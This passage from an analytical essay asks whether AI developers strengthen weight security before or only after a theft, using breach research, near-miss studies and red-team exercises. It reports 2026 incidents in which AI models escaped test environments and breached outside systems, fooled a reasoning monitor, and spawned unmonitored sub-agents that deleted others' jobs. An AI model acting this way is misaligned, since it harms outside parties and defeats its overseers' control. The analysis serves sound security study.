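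Exchanges also learn under much better conditions than an AI developer could expect. Binance knew almost at once that it had been robbed and what it had lost, and within a week it published an account of how the theft happened. It did so even though the attackers used a self-destruct mechanism that, according to Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, destroyed some of their tools and traces. After nine months, Microsoft still couldn't explain how its signing key had been stolen.

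Stolen cryptocurrency can often be traced even after it is laundered. Greig reports that the Binance thieves used about 12,000 accounts and moved funds to a new one every 25 seconds, but analysts could still follow many of the transfers. If exchanges struggle to keep up with state-backed thieves even with this much evidence, an AI developer that may never notice the theft of its weights will probably struggle more.

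However, exchanges also provide good evidence against a simple version of the thesis, because a company can keep earning after an irreversible loss. Bybit never got most of its Ether back, but it kept its customers' business and could earn fees on new trades, so its surviving share was high. A developer may be in a similar position if its next model soon replaces the stolen one and the intruder no longer has access.

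A developer might even survive a theft more easily than an exchange would, because it keeps its own copy of the model and has no depositors who might all ask for their money back.

But companies may learn less from a theft that does them less harm. Shaikh and Siponen found that few firms raised their security spending after breaches, most of which cost little. An exchange that lost a billion dollars can't ignore the loss, but a developer whose sales continue as normal might treat the theft of its weights as a minor problem, particularly if most of the damage falls on other people.

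Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official quoted by Greig, said North Korea uses stolen money to fund its weapons of mass destruction programme. Bybit covered its customers' losses and Binance has promised to do the same, but neither can undo what North Korea does with the money it keeps.

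## Can developers learn from other organisations' breaches, near misses and staged attacks?

An organisation can learn how attackers work without losing anything valuable. It can study breaches at other organisations, or its own near misses, incidents that could have caused a serious loss but did not. It can also arrange a red-team exercise, in which people attack it with its consent to find weaknesses. If a developer could learn as much in these ways as from a real theft of its weights, it wouldn't need to suffer a theft to learn how to prevent one.

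Binance is a discouraging example, because neither the Bybit theft nor an earlier intrusion at Binance itself prepared it well enough to prevent a much larger theft. But one company is weak evidence, and other industries have longer records.

### Fatal accidents in American coal mines

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) tested whether a fatal accident at an American coal mine made later ones less likely there and at other mines. The sample covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents between 1983 and 2006, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety*.

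| Earlier event | Fall in a mine's chance of a fatal accident | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85% | Two years, then it fades and is gone after about five |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7% | One year |
| Fatal accident at another US mine | 2.5–3% | Several years, with a peak after three or four |

So mines did learn from each other's accidents, but a mine's own accident improved its safety about 30 times as much as another mine's did. Small improvements still add up across a large industry. If all mines start with the same risk, about 30 mines that each become slightly safer prevent as many accidents as the one that had the accident and became 85% safer, and the United States had far more than 30 coal mines. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so if they learned from each other no better than mines did, one company's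 loss of its weights would do little to protect the rest.

AI developers would probably do better than the organisations in Madsen's sample. That sample averages about 39 fatal incidents a year, so most of them can't have stayed in the news for long. The first known theft of a frontier model's weights would alarm every other developer, much as the Target breach led many American companies to raise their security budgets.

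The lesson might not last, though. Madsen was surprised that a mine was just as dangerous four or five years after a fatal accident as before it, and suggested that staff turnover was one reason. About 37% of mining employees left each year. If they left at random, only about 10% of those who remembered an accident would still be there after five years. Another reason may be that a mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years on average, so its managers can easily forget how dangerous the work is. Both explanations are Madsen's opinions, since the data couldn't show why mines learned or forgot.

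BYU News also reports that the effect on other mines grew after three or four years, probably because of tighter regulation. Mines that seem to have learned from each other may therefore have partly been obeying new rules.

### Which failures teach the most

Organisations seem to learn more from nearby failures. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, examined whether other institutions' failures and near-failures helped American commercial banks to survive. Banks gained more from those in their own local market than from those elsewhere. They also gained more from other banks' near-failures than from outright failures, but found the failures and near-failures of thrifts, a type of savings institution, equally useful.

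One possible explanation is that a bank that nearly fails survives, so others can see what saved it. By analogy, a frontier developer would learn most from another developer's narrow escape from a theft of weights. It would learn less from a break-in at a retailer, because a retailer has very different systems and attackers.

The events an organisation can study are also a biased sample. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues that people who look only at existing companies can form false beliefs about good management, because the companies that failed are no longer there to study. Security staff have a related problem, because they can read about intruders who were caught, but the most skilful intruders may never appear in any published account. A developer that prepares only for the attacks it has read about will be less prepared for these skilful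 intruders.

### How shared information changes the case for waiting

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou argued in 2015 that companies would invest in security sooner if they shared more information, because they would have less to learn by waiting.

In the earlier example of the $1 million consultancy, the company was equally likely to face a serious or a minor threat. It expected to gain $440,000 by hiring the consultancy at once and $600,000 by waiting a month to find out which threat it faced. Suppose other firms can tell it before the year begins. If the threat is serious, the company hires at once and gains $1.4 million, and if not, it spends nothing. The average gain is $700,000, so the company does better to ask other firms than to wait.

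Less certain information can also justify hiring the consultancy immediately. By the same arithmetic, the company should do so if other firms' reports raise the chance of a serious threat from 50% to more than about 72%. If the reports instead lower the chance to below about 27%, hiring at once would lose money on average. Sharing therefore leads companies to spend their money better, sometimes by spending less.

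As in the ten-year example, such information is worth most to an owner who would lose everything in a first theft.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to breaches at their peers. *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance Evidence from Data Breaches* finds that after such breaches, companies without a breach of their own had fewer material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a company's internal controls. The result was similar for IT-related weaknesses alone. But auditors look for these flaws mainly to make sure that a company's accounts are reliable, so a company could have none and still protect its research servers poorly.

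Other responses do nothing to prevent a theft. *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings* finds that companies raised their cash from 23% of assets to almost 27% after a data breach and kept adding to it for up to three years. It also finds that the breaches affected their peers' cash holdings. Holding more cash is a sensible precaution for a company that expects lawsuits or a bad year, but a developer can't use it to regain sole control of a stolen model.

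### Why companies keep breaches to themselves

A company that describes its breach in detail suffers most of the resulting harm, while other companies get most of the benefit. It may lose customers or be sued, and if it hasn't finished repairing the flaw, the description may help the next attacker.

Competition also discourages companies from disclosing breaches. *Information security breaches and IT security investments* reports that investors can treat a breach at one company as a chance for its competitors to gain market power. When a company announced new security spending, however, investors expected its competitors to benefit from a safer network. A company therefore has good reason to publicise its security spending rather than its breaches, although other companies would learn more from the breaches.

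OpenAI's silence about its forum intrusion fits this pattern. A useful account of a break-in at a frontier developer might also have to describe the systems that protect its weights, which gives the developer a respectable reason to say little. Near misses are even easier to keep private because nobody outside the company has suffered a loss. EU law lets organisations choose whether to report them, as *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) explains.

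Developers could share some of this information privately, with each other or with a government agency. That would reduce the harm to their reputations, but each company would still be tempted to share less than it learns from the others.

### Why people draw the wrong lesson from a near miss

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes ways an organisation can learn from events that hardly ever happen. One is to study a single event much more closely and collect several people's interpretations of it. Another is to also study events that almost happened, or that people can imagine happening. For example, airlines have few collisions to study but many more near collisions.

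However, a near collision can persuade one person that the system is unsafe, because two aircraft came dangerously close, and another that it works, because the pilots avoided each other.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to take comfort from near misses, which they defined as events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In one experiment, students and NASA staff and contractors rated the manager of a space project that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose project had failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses felt less danger and chose a riskier option more often than people who didn't.

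Managers at an AI company could react the same way. An intruder might get into the research network, find nothing useful in the first hour and leave. The security team could report that nobody took any weights, and managers may conclude that the defences worked. If the intruder had found the weights in a different folder, the same managers would be asking why the defences had failed.

Organisations also tend to investigate small incidents badly. *Security Incident Response Criteria* (2015) cites research in which organisations cared more about removing an intruder and restoring their systems than about learning from the incident. Shaikh and Siponen note that managers often dismiss minor failures as random events.

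One narrow escape may do more harm than good. Kim, Kim and Miner (2009), in *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, studied American commercial banks founded between 1984 and 1998, including banks that had nearly failed and then recovered. A little of this recovery experience made a bank more likely to fail later, and it helped only after the bank had accumulated enough of it. They argue that managers with only one or two such events to learn from credit their recovery to the wrong actions and then rely on those actions.

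This seems to conflict with Kim and Miner's earlier finding that other banks' near-failures were especially useful. The number of events may explain the difference, since a bank can observe many near-failures at other banks but usually has very few of its own. A frontier developer is worse off than a bank because it has few competitors and they rarely disclose their near misses.

### Estimating how close a near miss came

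The nuclear industry uses a method called precursor analysis to learn more from near misses. Engineers take an incident that ended safely and estimate how likely it was to become an accident, given the safeguards that were still in place. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) suggests using similar methods for cyber incidents.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an intruder who has taken over an employee's account has a 10% chance of getting into the research network, then a 20% chance of reaching the weights, and then a 50% chance of copying them out before anybody reacts. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of theft. An intruder who has already reached the research network has a 10% chance of stealing the weights. If in one year a developer had five intrusions that got only as far as an employee's account and one that reached the research network, its chance of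 losing the weights that year was about 14%, even though it lost nothing.

A manager who sees a figure of 14% can't easily treat the year as a success. The figure is only as accurate as the estimates behind it, though, and a developer may have no idea whether the 20% should be 2% or 80%. The calculation also requires records of incidents that cost nothing. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* points out that a database that accepts only events above a minimum financial loss can miss precursors.

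### The AI models that reached outside systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers had to respond to failures that were embarrassing and harmful but easy for the companies to survive. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed test environment, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI called it a "significant security incident", according to Fortune (2026).

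The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were meant to attack simulated targets, but an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Two of the three affected organisations didn't know about the activity until Anthropic contacted them, according to UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that a Google model had also got into three outside systems.

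This is a good example of one developer learning from another. Anthropic might not have looked when it did if OpenAI had kept its own incident private. OpenAI also published enough detail for Anthropic to recreate parts of the incident in simulation and test its models on them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first report, describes what the company changed:

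- It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own.
- It built a monitor that watches for a model trying to leave its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
- It moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests into stronger isolation, and had unreleased models make further attempts to escape so that it could fix any weaknesses they found.
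- It paused some higher-risk training exercises for several weeks, and a few were still on hold at the end of August.
- It asked outside testers to keep models off the internet by default, check the isolation before each test, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it throughout.

These were quick and fairly expensive changes for a company in a close race. Anthropic said it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the way each test environment was set up, when it needed several. Two years earlier, RAND had recommended protecting weights with several independent layers, but Anthropic hadn't fully applied that principle to its tests until something went wrong.

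Anthropic had also worked company-wide to strengthen its security that spring, before it knew about any of these incidents. It wrote that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. That supports the argument for learning from incidents, since people who plan ahead can overlook an entire part of their operations. But the missing safeguard was not hard to think of, since it only required checking before each test whether the environment was connected to the internet.

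The investigation took longer than the repairs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test, but left out some that it should have included. It noticed the gap while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious, and agreed to let METR investigate independently.

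Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and too willing to cause harm to finish the task. Microsoft had likewise published an explanation for the theft of its signing key before it had the evidence. Anthropic could test and correct its first explanation because it had kept complete transcripts, whereas a company investigating stolen weights might have only 90 days of logs.

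In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's new blocking monitor reliably caught the behaviour. But another new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

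These incidents are only indirect evidence about protecting weights. Nobody was trying to steal anything, and Anthropic says its internal security played no part in the three incidents it reported in July. However, the same kinds of controls, especially limits on outgoing traffic, keep a model inside a test environment and its weights inside a data centre. The incidents also show that a developer can make large changes without losing its weights. But outsiders suffered most of the direct harm, and the changes came after public disclosure and at a time of wide concern about AI safety, so a private near miss might have led to much smaller changes.

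### Staged attacks on OpenAI and Anthropic

On 25 July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron used Claude to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts by combining two critical software flaws, Slashdot reports. It took them less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). They say they reached an internal code repository before reporting the flaws to OpenAI (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI*, 2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme.

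A code repository can contain the training techniques a rival would most want. OpenAI received a report about the two flaws, but if a hostile government had found them first, the company might have lost some of its know-how without ever finding out.

Three months later, the start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company only months before.

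The two companies gave different accounts. The table draws on *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) and *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Its agents needed less than 12 hours to find paths to sensitive information | Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
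| What the agents reached | Salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, some about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, but no weights, source code or customer conversations |
| Discovery | It notified Anthropic of what it had found | Monitoring had already flagged some of the activity, and Anthropic cut off access the same day |
| Conduct | It kept its access to data to a minimum | It broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all its testing, and overstated the risk to national security |

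The two companies' accounts are mostly compatible. The agents could have failed for days against Anthropic's own software and then needed only 12 hours once they turned to its suppliers' products. Both companies also had something to gain from their version. Anthropic needed to reassure its customers. Cathedral sells AI-driven cybersecurity and was valued at $1.4 billion. Yildirim writes that one of Cathedral's founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic.

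An unnamed Trump administration official concluded that if a new start-up could hack Anthropic with AI agents, Chinese hackers might not be far behind (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). That worry is reasonable for business systems, but there is much less reason to extend it to the model weights, which Anthropic says the agents never reached.

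Even so, salary details, job offers and internal messages would help a thief choose which of Anthropic's employees to deceive or bribe. The Binance thieves also began by learning about Binance's staff. In a precursor analysis, this incident would count as a first step towards the weights, with most of the barriers still in place.

Other companies can learn only a little from the staged entry at Anthropic. Chowdhary reports that nobody had named the suppliers or the flaws, so a company that uses the same software can't check whether it has the same problem. Anthropic may have learned more because an outsider found the weakness. In Shaikh and Siponen's study, British firms were more likely to increase security spending after a costly breach if a third party had discovered it. A staged entry costs much less than those breaches did, but it can still get a board's attention.

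### Five months inside a US government agency

Bug hunters usually report a flaw soon after finding it. A full red-team exercise can go on much longer and test whether anyone notices the intrusion. In July 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published an account of its red-team exercise against another, unnamed federal agency. The red team imitated a hostile state and gave the target's defenders no warning.

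The red team got in through a web server with a known, unpatched flaw and, separately, by sending deceptive emails to staff. It told a few trusted contacts at the agency about the server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install an available fix. The red team then took control of the agency's main Windows network and crossed into a partner organisation's systems. The defenders didn't notice for about five months.

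That is somewhat longer than the 122-day median that Mandiant found for espionage. If the intruders had been real and had left unnoticed, the break-in would never have appeared in any statistics. Because the attack was staged, CISA could show the defenders afterwards what they had missed.

Staged attacks can restore some of the learning that an irrecoverable theft prevents. Böhme and Moore's adaptive defender can't learn from attacks if the first successful one takes the whole asset. A red team can reveal the weakest link without taking the asset, so the defender can adapt again. But the red team has to find the weakness a thief would have used, and the defender has to fix it before the thief arrives. An agency that takes two weeks to install an existing fix might be too slow.

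A developer can also use staged thefts to estimate how likely it is to notice a real one, for instance by having a red team copy a worthless file as large as its weights. It would need a fair number of attempts. If its staff detected five out of five staged thefts, their true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, because at that rate they would have a 5% chance of catching all five. Ten out of ten would suggest a rate of at least 74%, and the developer would need 29 out of 29 to be equally confident that the rate is above 90%. In the earlier example, waiting was worthwhile only if the owner had at least a 49% to 57% chance of noticing a theft, so five out of five would be barely enough to show that waiting was worthwhile.

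### What staged attackers can't imitate

These estimates also assume that real thieves are no better than the red team. Red teams have to obey the law and their client's rules, so they can't threaten an employee's family, recruit a spy and wait three years, or tamper with chips at a factory. The state operations at the top of RAND's scale are also far larger than any ordinary exercise. A detection rate measured against a red team therefore probably overstates how often a developer would detect a state.

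Suppliers are another gap in staged attacks, because a developer can authorise attacks on its own systems but not on those of the companies it depends on. The Bybit thieves got in through a supplier, and some of the access at Fireworks AI also came through one. The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral also shows that realistic testing can be awkward. A company needs rules to tell which intrusions are part of a test, but a real intruder would ignore those rules.

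A developer usually learns more from failing a red-team test than from passing one. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that its defences are strong. Strong defences would stop a particular red team 95% of the time, and weak ones would stop it 60% of the time, because the team has limited time and can't use every method. If the team is stopped, the chance that the defences are strong rises only to 61%. If it gets in, the chance falls to 11%. These figures are invented, but passing a test is weak evidence of strong defences if weak defences would often pass it too.

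A developer that passes a test because the red team ran out of time has had something like a near miss, but managers may count it as a success, as people tend to do with near misses. The developer could reduce this risk by asking the red team how far it got and what it would have tried next, or by starting the next exercise with the first defences already breached. AI agents should make it cheaper to repeat such exercises often, though they also make attacks cheaper for everyone else.

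## How far have AI developers invested without a known theft of weights?

No theft of a frontier developer's weights has become public, yet several developers have tightened their security considerably since early 2025. Their defences would probably stop most criminals, but probably not a capable state that made their weights a priority.

### Anthropic's stricter standard of May 2025

Anthropic ties its safeguards to what its models can do, under a policy it first published in September 2023. It uses two levels of protection. ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2) is the baseline, and ASL-3 covers models that could meaningfully help people cause severe harm, for instance with biological weapons, if anyone could use them freely. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3.

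Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It called the step precautionary and provisional because it hadn't established that the model had passed the threshold at which its policy required ASL-3. No known theft prompted the change, and Anthropic had been preparing for at least seven months. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still shows the security plans it announced in October 2024, parts of which were already in place. Employees would need approval to access weights, and their access would be temporary. Company computers would run only trusted software. Anthropic would also sweep its offices for listening devices and plant fake model weights to catch intruders.

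Anthropic invested in security before anyone was known to have stolen a model, because of what a thief might be able to do with one. This is the best evidence against the view that AI developers invest only after a breach.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on access to weights. The table shows five of them. The weaknesses in the last column are general, not known flaws at Anthropic.

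| Control | How it hinders a thief | How a thief might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the rate of outgoing data | Copying terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice | Send the data slowly |
| A second employee must approve access to weights | One stolen account isn't enough | Take over two accounts, or deceive the second employee |
| Staff computers run only approved software | Malware like that in the fake coding test at Binance can't start | Abuse software that is already approved |
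| Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | A stolen login soon expires | Stay on the employee's computer until the next login |
| Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks | Stolen credentials don't work on the thief's own machines | Work from a computer inside the network |

Anthropic's limit on outgoing data helps more the lower it is set, but Anthropic hasn't published the figure. A thief could send out two terabytes in about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, or in 18 and a half days at 10. Either limit would give the defenders longer to react if their monitoring works, but wouldn't stop a thief who has months.

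### New hires and restricted offices

OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times article of 24 November 2026. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff. In 2025, it also set up a national security advisory council whose members include a former senator and a former CIA deputy director.

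Three years after letting almost anyone download Llama 2, Meta keeps most of its employees out of the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

These measures mainly control who can enter a room, attend a meeting or get a job, so they may protect algorithmic insights more than weights. Some also serve other purposes. For example, an advisory council of former officials can help a company sell to the government as well as resist spies.

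Some of these steps could be responses to the recording device found at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding the device in an executive conference room (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested*, October 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

However, OpenAI had hired Mahairas more than a year before the arrest and had announced in September 2024 that it would divide up information more strictly. It's less clear whether the CIA hires and the turnstiles came before or after the device.

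| Step | Timing | Known incident behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 | May 2025 | None |
| OpenAI hires Mahairas | August 2025 | None, though it had the forum intrusion in 2023 |
| Anthropic sets up its advisory council | 2025 | None |
| Anthropic closes a route that contractors used to reach its models | April 2026 | Contractors had obtained an access key |
| Anthropic isolates risky tests and blocks escape attempts | Summer 2026 | Its models had got into outside systems |
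| OpenAI's CIA hires and office barriers | Reported November 2026 | Unclear |
| Meta's restricted building | Reported November 2026 | None |

"None" in the table means only that no incident is publicly known. A company may have had a near miss that it kept private. Anthropic said in a filing before its stock-market listing that people using false identities have already tried to get jobs there, so its staff vetting may be partly a response to failed attempts.

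Companies can also react to incidents elsewhere. Constantin's article includes the case of a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a software company, among those that drew Silicon Valley's attention to state espionage.

### At or just below SL3

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3, the middle level of RAND's scale. According to Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, the newspaper relied on two people who knew the results of security assessments. A developer at SL3 can expect to stop criminal syndicates but not leading state-backed groups.

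Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told a newspaper that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on security, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

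Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection because many of the measures in RAND's scale can't be seen from outside. But the lack of access could have made the rating either too low or too high, since an outside assessor might miss a defence that the company keeps secret, or might not notice that a defence on paper doesn't work in practice. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account, and nobody has published the assessments.

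The break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 by Hacktron, a small Indian firm, gives a little more evidence. It took only three people, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). By RAND's measures, an operation of that size is closer to SL2 than to SL3. But nobody has reported that the three reached any weights, and a developer could protect its accounts weakly and still guard its weights at SL3.

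Anthropic may be at SL3 or slightly below it, but either way the company agrees that it can't reliably stop the most capable states from stealing its weights.

### Attackers that Anthropic leaves out of scope

In its February report, Anthropic excludes three groups from the attackers that ASL-3 should stop:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for instance with new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider;
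- about ten non-state groups that have resources like a state's and can exploit flaws nobody else knows about;
- "sophisticated insiders".

The third exclusion is broader than it sounds because Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access, not skill. The term covers any insider who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An engineer who needs the weights for routine work would therefore count as sophisticated.

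RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so Anthropic could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3. This makes the reported rating more plausible. Anthropic still has some defence against its own staff, because the rule requiring a second person's approval also hinders a dishonest employee.

Anthropic kept these limits in its next risk report, published in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, summarises its appendix on weight security. In the appendix, Anthropic wrote that it couldn't yet defend against sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack, and that no other frontier developer could either. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems, just as RAND couldn't inspect Anthropic's, so its claim about them is also a judgement from outside.

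The August report lists the same ten controls as the February one, with caveats on six of them removed from the public version. Anthropic also expects protection to get harder, for three reasons. It is adding computing power from many suppliers, some with less mature security. Models are improving faster than defences. And as Anthropic makes it harder to distil its models or misuse its service, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

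Two incidents in the August report are relevant to whether Anthropic would notice a theft. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, they could use several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, and the contractors never reached the weights.

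In the other incident, an employee set an AI agent to work on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other, unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because the jobs had disappeared, whereas copying a file would have left nothing missing.

The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic has published more about its weaknesses than it had to. A developer that publishes less may look safer without being safer.

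### Has Anthropic met its own commitments?

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the security standard. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. On its policy page, Anthropic calls this a minor revision.

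This short edit greatly widened the exclusion. The old exclusion did not cover a dishonest engineer acting alone, as Linwei Ding was when he copied Google's files. The new one does if the engineer's job gives access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic was able to adopt ASL-3 early partly because it now promised less. The timing looks bad, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. A more favourable reading is that Anthropic realised it couldn't honestly promise to stop insiders and corrected the policy before relying on it.

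People have also publicly disputed whether Anthropic meets the narrower standard. Claude runs on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so part of the dispute is about people at those companies who can physically reach the machines. One Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, the weights were highly protected even against partners' staff who had no authorised access to them. The employee stressed that this was a personal impression and that someone else at the company was responsible for the decision. They added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

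Outsiders can't settle this, because the answer depends on unpublished arrangements with the cloud companies. It has also become harder to check Anthropic against its own policy. Earlier versions listed specific controls that each level required, which an outside auditor could check. Anthropic found the lists too rigid and now judges its protections mainly against general aims, such as being "highly protected against most attackers".

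### Google DeepMind, xAI and Chinese developers

The assessments the Financial Times described cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind and xAI have no comparable public rating, so we shouldn't assume that either is better or worse. Google has long experience defending its own data centres, but Ding copied its files for almost a year.

Several leading Chinese developers are in a different position because they publish their weights. Z.ai, for example, doesn't need to guard GLM-5.3 once anyone can download it, though the company may still have unreleased models and training techniques to keep secret.

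### Why hasn't security gone further?

There are at least five plausible explanations for the gap between the security these companies have and what it would take to stop a state. More than one could be true.

Developers may be putting off the most expensive defences until somebody suffers a theft. Anthropic's adoption of ASL-3 counts against a strong version of this idea. The evidence better fits a weaker version, that developers prepare for attacks other companies have already suffered but put off defences against the theft of weights by a state, which no company is publicly known to have experienced. Anthropic's response to its models' break-ins in the summer of 2026 shows that an incident can still prompt changes that planning had missed.

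The missing defences may be a greater burden on research time than on budgets. Rosen said that better security would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and limiting what employees can see (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures can all slow the development of new models. For example, a larger security budget doesn't recover the day a researcher loses waiting for approval to run an experiment.

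Delay hurts a company more if its competitors don't slow down too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. This suggests that Anthropic thinks some measures make more sense if everyone adopts them. But Anthropic also paused some training exercises for weeks after the incidents of summer 2026, so competition doesn't rule out every delay.

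**Technical difficulty.** Nobody yet knows how to build some of the strongest defences, and RAND expected SL5 to take years. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard Harris, co-author of a report on data-centre security, warned that dozens of existing sites might be impossible to upgrade. According to the report, even the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable to theft.

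Technical difficulty is a good explanation for not reaching SL5 but a poor one for being just below SL3, because a company can already buy or build much of what SL3 requires. Harris's warning about unfinished sites also suggests that the shortfall is partly a matter of choice, since a company can change a design more easily than a finished building.

A developer may be spending about as much on security as its own losses would justify, even though much of the damage from a theft could fall on other people.

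The potential harm to others has probably grown. In June 2024, Daniela Amodei thought that a theft of Anthropic's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Faisal reports that the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. US authorities said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). Even so, a foreign government might want the discoveries as much as the models that made them. A mathematical result could fit in a short document, so limits on bulk transfers would not protect it.

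Anthropic decides which models need ASL-3 by how dangerous they could be, not by how much they earn, which counts against this last explanation. For example, it doesn't require ASL-3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, even though it classes that model as a major commercial one. A company that cared only about its own losses would have less reason to decide this way, though it might do so to protect its reputation.

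The explanations make different predictions, so better evidence could help to separate them.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a loss | Spending jumps after a theft at a rival, with no new rule or technology | Developers pay for costly defences against attacks that nobody has yet suffered |
| Slower research | Developers have the defences that only cost money and lack the ones that take researchers' time | Defences that wouldn't slow anyone are missing too |
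| Competition | Developers accept slow measures if their rivals must adopt them as well | Developers resist even a rule that binds everyone |
| Technical difficulty | Developers use every defence available and are funding work on the rest | Defences that were available in 2024 are still missing |
| Harm that falls on others | Security follows a model's commercial value | A dangerous model that earns little gets the strictest protection |

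Technical difficulty probably explains much of the gap to SL5, while the shortfall around SL3 seems to have more to do with cost, speed and competition. This judgement is tentative because the public can see what developers announce but not what they decided against.

The most useful records would be the security teams' requests, with their dates and the managers' answers and reasons. If managers mostly refused because a measure would delay a model, that would support the explanations about speed and competition. If they approved most requests and the work is still unfinished, technical difficulty would be a much more likely explanation. A request that managers refused in 2024 and approved the week after an incident would be a clear case of breach-driven learning.

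## What could bring the investment forward to before the first loss?

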